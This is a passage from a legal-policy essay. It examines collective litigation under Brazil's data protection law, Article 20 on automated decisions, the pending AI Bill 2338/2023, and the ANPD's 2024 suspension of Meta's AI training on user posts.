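The cases support his advice on remedies better than his advice on preparation. The Lulu prosecutors sued alone, less than three weeks after the app made the news, and won. The Gmail prosecutors opened an inquiry in 2015, sued in November 2016 and lost. Asking for an order does not guarantee success either. Prosecutors asked for one against both Google and Telefônica, but in both cases failed to persuade the judges that a practice customers had accepted was illegal.

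### Later cases

Two suits against Facebook in Minas Gerais had almost the opposite result from the one Zanatta's advice would suggest. A consumer association, the Instituto Defesa Coletiva, sued in 2019 over several security failures. The trial court, the 29ª Vara Cível da Comarca de Belo Horizonte (2023), awarded R$10 million in collective damages in each suit and R$5,000 to every user directly affected by the leaks, but refused the orders the association had requested. The judge later clarified that users would have to prove that the leak had exposed their own sensitive data, not just that they had an account.

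Facebook argued on appeal that the association had merely bundled individual claims, since different users had lost different data. It also blamed outside attackers for one of the main incidents and said that the LGPD could not apply to events before it came into force. In *Apelação Cível Nº 1.0000.24.174731-0/001* (2025), a majority of the appeal judges rejected Facebook's appeal and upheld the individual awards. They held that Facebook should pay consumers directly and that the association did not need its members' authorisation to sue. The court in Sigilo's case had treated the lack of authorisation as an obstacle.

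The dissenting judge, Luiz Carlos Gomes da Mata, would have removed the individual awards because each user's damage depended on separate facts. He would also have held Facebook responsible for only one of three incidents, arguing that no system is completely secure and that attackers exploit unknown flaws. Zanatta warns litigants to expect this kind of reasoning about individual damage, but it did not prevail here. Claims for individual payment can therefore succeed, though they remain risky. *Relatório do Painel nos Tribunais* (2026), a survey of rulings on the LGPD, reports that Brazilian courts disagree about whether to presume moral damage after a leak.

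Collective moral damages are uncertain as well. In *Recurso Especial nº 2060852 / SP* (2026), the Superior Court of Justice called them exceptional and required rigorous proof of an actual injury to the community's fundamental values. This standard is not specific to data, but it is hard to reconcile with the first ViaQuatro judgment, in which a potential injury was enough. The ruling strengthens Zanatta's argument for seeking court orders.

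The largest test so far is a case against WhatsApp similar to one Zanatta imagined in his book. His hypothetical lawsuit sought to stop WhatsApp from transferring users' metadata to the other companies in the Meta group, and he classified the right at stake as strictly collective. Federal prosecutors and Idec filed the real case on 16 July 2024, seeking R$1.733 billion, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Filed MPF and Idec public lawsuit against Whatsapp regarding alleged violations*. They alleged that WhatsApp had explained its 2021 privacy policy inadequately and pressed users to let it share their data with Facebook and Instagram. The preparation resembled what Zanatta recommends, in that a petition from the campaign group Ekō had led prosecutors to open a civil inquiry in 2021, as Idec notes.

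The plaintiffs based the sum on European penalties for similar violations and on WhatsApp's roughly 150 million Brazilian users, Brasil de Fato reported. The sum comes to less than R$12 per user. The plaintiffs also sued the ANPD for failing to act against WhatsApp and asked the court to order the agency to hand over its files on the 2021 policy, according to TRF3, the regional federal court.

In August 2024 a federal judge granted an injunction barring WhatsApp from sharing data for the other Meta companies' own purposes, such as personalised advertising. The judge also required protection equivalent to the European Union's and gave WhatsApp 90 days to let users withdraw from the 2021 policy, according to Rede Onda Digital's *Justiça proíbe WhatsApp de compartilhar com Meta dados de usuários brasileiros*. As in both metro cases, the plaintiffs obtained an order within weeks, but it was provisional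 and left the legality of the policy and the claim for damages to a later judgment.

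## Automated decisions and AI systems

Most of the lawsuits so far concerned how companies collect and share data. The LGPD also covers automated decisions about people, but through an individual right. Article 20, which Zanatta quotes, lets people request a review of decisions that are based solely on automated processing and affect their interests. It expressly includes decisions that define their personal, professional, consumer or credit profile.

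A human does not have to carry out the review. The 2018 text required review by a natural person, but the government removed those words by provisional measure that December. Congress tried to restore human review in 2019, but President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed the change, arguing that the requirement would make many start-ups' business models unworkable and reduce the supply of credit. The veto stood, so a company can argue that a second automated check is enough. The company must explain its criteria and procedures on request but may withhold trade secrets, in which case the ANPD may audit the system for discrimination.

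Suppose a lender's software refuses every loan applicant who scores below 600. It deducts 50 points from everyone in one neighbourhood because earlier borrowers there defaulted more often. Of 2,000 residents who apply, 400 fall below 600 only because of the deduction. One of them, Ana, would have scored 630 but gets 580.

If Ana asks for a review, the lender may find that it recorded her salary wrongly, and the correction may get her the loan. If her data are accurate, the software will give her a score of 580 again. A human reviewer could make an exception for her, but her neighbours would still lose 50 points. If 20 of the 400 ask for a review and all succeed, 380 remain without a loan, and the next applicants face the same rule. Residents who passed despite the deduction may be paying more interest without knowing that there is anything to review.

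Ana would also struggle to prove the effect of her address from her own file, because she would need to compare it with the files of similar applicants elsewhere. Prosecutors could demand that comparison through a civil inquiry, and a court could order the lender to drop the deduction for everyone. An ANPD audit could also reveal the effect, but article 20 provides for one only when a company has refused to explain itself.

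A collective claim might still fail. If residents do default more often, the lender will call the deduction ordinary risk assessment and say that other borrowers would pay for its removal. The plaintiffs would have a better case if they showed that the address is a proxy for race, or that applicants' own payment records predict default equally well. Both arguments depend on how the rule affects thousands of people, which a review of Ana's application would not show.

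### The collective rights that Zanatta finds missing

Articles 22 and 42 of the LGPD let groups go to court, but Zanatta observes that the law gives them no explicit rights over high-risk processing. He lists four such rights, naming civil society organisations as the holders of one and minority groups as the holders of another. The holders shown in the table for the other two are inferences from his music app example. Where he does not specify whom a right would bind, the table's entry is also an inference.

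| Missing right | Who would use it | Against whom | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| To question how an impact report was made | Civil society organisations | The organisation that wrote the report | Asking why a lender never compared refusals by neighbourhood |
| To contest inferences about a category of people | Prosecutors, public defenders and associations | The company that draws or uses the inference | Disputing that residents of an area are bad payers |
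| To take part in defining and assessing high-risk processing | Associations and affected groups | The organisation assessing its own processing | Arguing that automated loan refusals are high-risk |
| To stop a highly repressive technology before it spreads | Minority groups | Its developer or user, including the state | Blocking a facial recognition system |

The right to contest inferences would add most to existing law, because it would avoid the dispute over article 12. A plaintiff would challenge what a company concludes about a category, without having to show whose data the company holds.

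Zanatta's proposal for stopping repressive technologies is much less developed. He does not explain what a minority group would have to prove, or what should happen if another group wants the technology. Courts can already act early, as a judge did when she barred facial recognition in the São Paulo metro before it was running. A new right would add little unless it let the group block a technology without persuading a judge, and that power would be hard to justify.

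Rights to participate are limited in a different way, because nobody can invite a group that an algorithm has not yet formed. Organisations can speak for older people or for the residents of a neighbourhood, so participation would work best for groups like these, which people already recognise. Zanatta's theory, however, is most original in its treatment of unrecognised groups.

### What the AI bill would change

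Zanatta's book is about data protection, but its diagnosis also applies to AI because he includes machine learning among the causes of discrimination against groups. Brazil's main attempt to regulate AI is Bill 2338/2023, which Senator Rodrigo Pacheco introduced. It would sort AI systems by risk and create an oversight system under the ANPD. The Senate passed the bill on 10 December 2024 (Brasil de Fato, 2024), and it went to the Chamber of Deputies in March 2025 (Senado Federal, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*, 2023).

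The special committee on artificial intelligence in Brazil's Chamber of Deputies held 12 hearings between May and September 2025. In *Audiências Públicas da Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados*, Rodrigues, Novoa and Mendonça (2025) counted the speakers from the second hearing onwards and found that 33.1% came from the private sector and 21.6% from civil society. Three consecutive hearings in August, on competitiveness and infrastructure, had no civil society speakers.

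In June 2026 the president of the Chamber said that the rapporteur was still drafting his report and that a vote would depend on agreement with the Senate, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana e condiciona a alinhamento* (2026). By July Congress had postponed the vote until after the elections, as Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported. On 23 November the columnist Matheus Leitão described the bill as stalled and attributed the delay to a well-organised group of deputies aligned with the technology platforms, in *Após agro, Bíblia e bala, Congresso ganha a bancada das big techs* (2026).

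The Senate's text would nevertheless move the law some way towards Zanatta's position. It gives rights to the "person or group" affected by an AI system, whereas article 20 gives them to the individual data subject. Everyone affected would have the right to know that they are interacting with AI and to have unlawful discriminatory bias corrected, whether it is direct or indirect. For high-risk systems, the person or group could also demand an explanation, contest a decision, recommendation or prediction, and obtain human review. The right to human review would depend on the context, the risk and the state of technology.

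If the lender's model counted as high-risk, Ana's neighbours could use these rights as a group. They would not need to show that the decision was solely automated, and the wording does not depend on whether the company holds data that identify them. It is uncertain whether a court would accept a purely statistical cluster as an affected group, but the text allows that reading more easily than article 20 does.

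The bill's provisions on participation are weaker. Developers or users of high-risk systems would have to assess the systems' effects on fundamental rights before releasing them and update the assessment afterwards. Authorities would decide when the public must take part. They would also have to allow public participation before classifying new uses as high-risk, which comes close to what Zanatta wants. But a company's preliminary assessment of its own system's risk would be optional. The bill would ban some uses, including social scoring by public authorities, but it would give minority groups no power of their own to stop a technology.

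Collective enforcement is less of a gap. The original text of Brazil's AI bill, *Projeto de Lei N° 2338, de 2023* (Pacheco, 2023), expressly allowed people to defend their rights under it in court, individually or collectively. Even without such a clause, prosecutors and associations could sue over an AI system under the Public Civil Action Law.

Zanatta's organisation, Data Privacy Brasil, has asked the Chamber to go further. Its *Contribuições à Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (2025) proposes that people and groups affected by high-risk systems have a right to take part in impact assessments, and that organisations representing collective and diffuse interests be able to exercise this right for them. Companies would have to consider objections to the system itself and invite vulnerable groups to take part. Participation would be compulsory unless the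 authority simplified or waived the requirement.

The submission lists Zanatta as one of the organisation's three directors but presents the proposals as the collective work of its researchers. Reading them as his own view is therefore an inference, although the proposed right to take part in assessments closely matches a gap he identified in 2023. The proposals are weaker than the book's in one respect, because affected groups would be heard but could not block a system.

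TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026) reports that a Chamber committee also approved a narrower, separate consumer bill in June 2026, with a right to human review of automated decisions and audits against algorithmic discrimination. The bill would restore the human review that Bolsonaro vetoed. The audits would help Ana's neighbours more than human review would, since an auditor could compare whole groups of applicants.

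### Meta and the data used to train AI

While Congress debated the bill, the ANPD applied the LGPD to AI training. In June 2024 Meta introduced a privacy policy that allowed it to train generative AI on public posts by its Brazilian users. On 2 July the ANPD ordered Meta to stop immediately or be fined R$50,000 a day. It doubted that Meta could rely on "legitimate interest", a ground in the LGPD for processing data without consent. It also objected that Meta had informed users poorly, made it hard for them to refuse and failed to protect children's data.

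The ANPD lifted the suspension on 30 August, after Meta agreed to notify users, simplify the objection form and exclude under-18s' accounts for the time being. The suspension had protected everyone, but afterwards Meta could train on any adult's public posts unless that person objected.

Data Privacy Brasil considers this kind of enforcement insufficient. In its 2025 submission, the organization points out that X, LinkedIn and Meta had begun using people's data for AI training by default, by changing their terms and policies. It describes the right to object under the LGPD as ineffective in practice and asks Congress to create a specific right to object to AI training.

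That would make refusal easier, but by Zanatta's own reasoning it would leave the collective part of the problem largely unsolved. A model trained on other people's posts can still be used to infer things about someone who objected, just as Adam's photographs led the police to Ben. If only a small share of users object, the model will probably change very little. The proposal is still consistent with his theory.

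### Regulators, risk duties and the cost of litigation

The Meta case is also a good argument for relying on a regulator, because the ANPD acted within days, covered the whole country and did not need a plaintiff. In *O Tecnobrega da regulação de plataformas*, Rená (2026) considers the ANPD the best available arbiter for digital platforms, given that Congress is inactive. A specialised agency can also follow a system as it changes, while a judge usually has to rule on the version the plaintiffs describe.

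The ANPD, now the National Data Protection Agency, is trying to build the expertise this would take. Lobato (2026), in *ANPD terá centro de IA e reforça estrutura para fiscalizar novas tecnologias*, reports that the agency is setting up an AI centre to train staff and give them computing infrastructure. Lucas Anjos, who heads its technological innovation department, said that AI was already a main concern of the enforcement and regulation teams, whatever happens to the bills in Congress. The agency still hires outside consultants for some of its analysis. Queiroz (2026), in *ANPD paga R$ 82,8 mil por consultoria para estudos ligados à sua*, identified five consultancies costing about R$83,000 each for studies on subjects including AI, children and digital advertising.

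Zanatta writes that adequate protection of collective rights necessarily involves an autonomous authority, but he wants lawsuits as well. The WhatsApp case supports the need for lawsuits, since the plaintiffs sued the ANPD itself for failing to act. Regulation and lawsuits can also work together, because an agency's files may supply the evidence for a lawsuit.

Risk duties on developers are a stronger alternative to the rights Zanatta says are missing. If the lender had to test its model before using it, it could discover the effect of the neighbourhood deduction before refusing anyone. Lawsuits and participation can both fail because nobody suspects that a category exists, but testing would not depend on that suspicion. A duty to test for unexpected clusters could also protect groups that have no organisation to speak for them.

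However, the company would be judging its own product. Zanatta similarly criticises the LGPD's impact reports because outside organisations have no recognised right to question the method behind them. His argument suggests that under the AI bill, a lender could complete every required step and still leave out the comparison that mattered. Regulators could order that comparison, so the case for participation rights depends partly on how closely regulators read the assessments.

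Data Privacy Brasil proposes a minimum method that would make omissions easier to spot. Companies would have to record how their system works, how many people it might affect and what tests they ran for discriminatory effects. The organisation says this would also help companies, because without a common method an authority could punish a firm that had assessed its system in good faith. It also fears that if each industry had to wait for its own regulator to write the rules, some would escape enforcement for longer than others.

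Businesses worry about cost and unpredictability. The Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026) argued that the bill could undermine the legal certainty it promises if Congress leaves it unchanged. But FIEMG (2025), the industry federation of Minas Gerais, accepted that the lack of a specific law also creates uncertainty, and called for clear rules that protect rights without holding back innovation.

The concern about litigation is reasonable. One credit model could lead to individual requests for review, an ANPD investigation and a public civil action, which might produce different results. A large bank can afford to respond to all three more easily than a start-up can. Requiring participation would add costs even for systems that harm nobody, although Data Privacy Brasil's proposal would let the authority waive the requirement.

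Zanatta advises plaintiffs to seek court orders instead of compensation to help them win, but this would also reduce the financial risk for companies. A company that has to remove one unlawful rule may pay less than one that owes damages to every customer. The saving would be less certain if the company had to retrain a machine-learning model to remove the rule.
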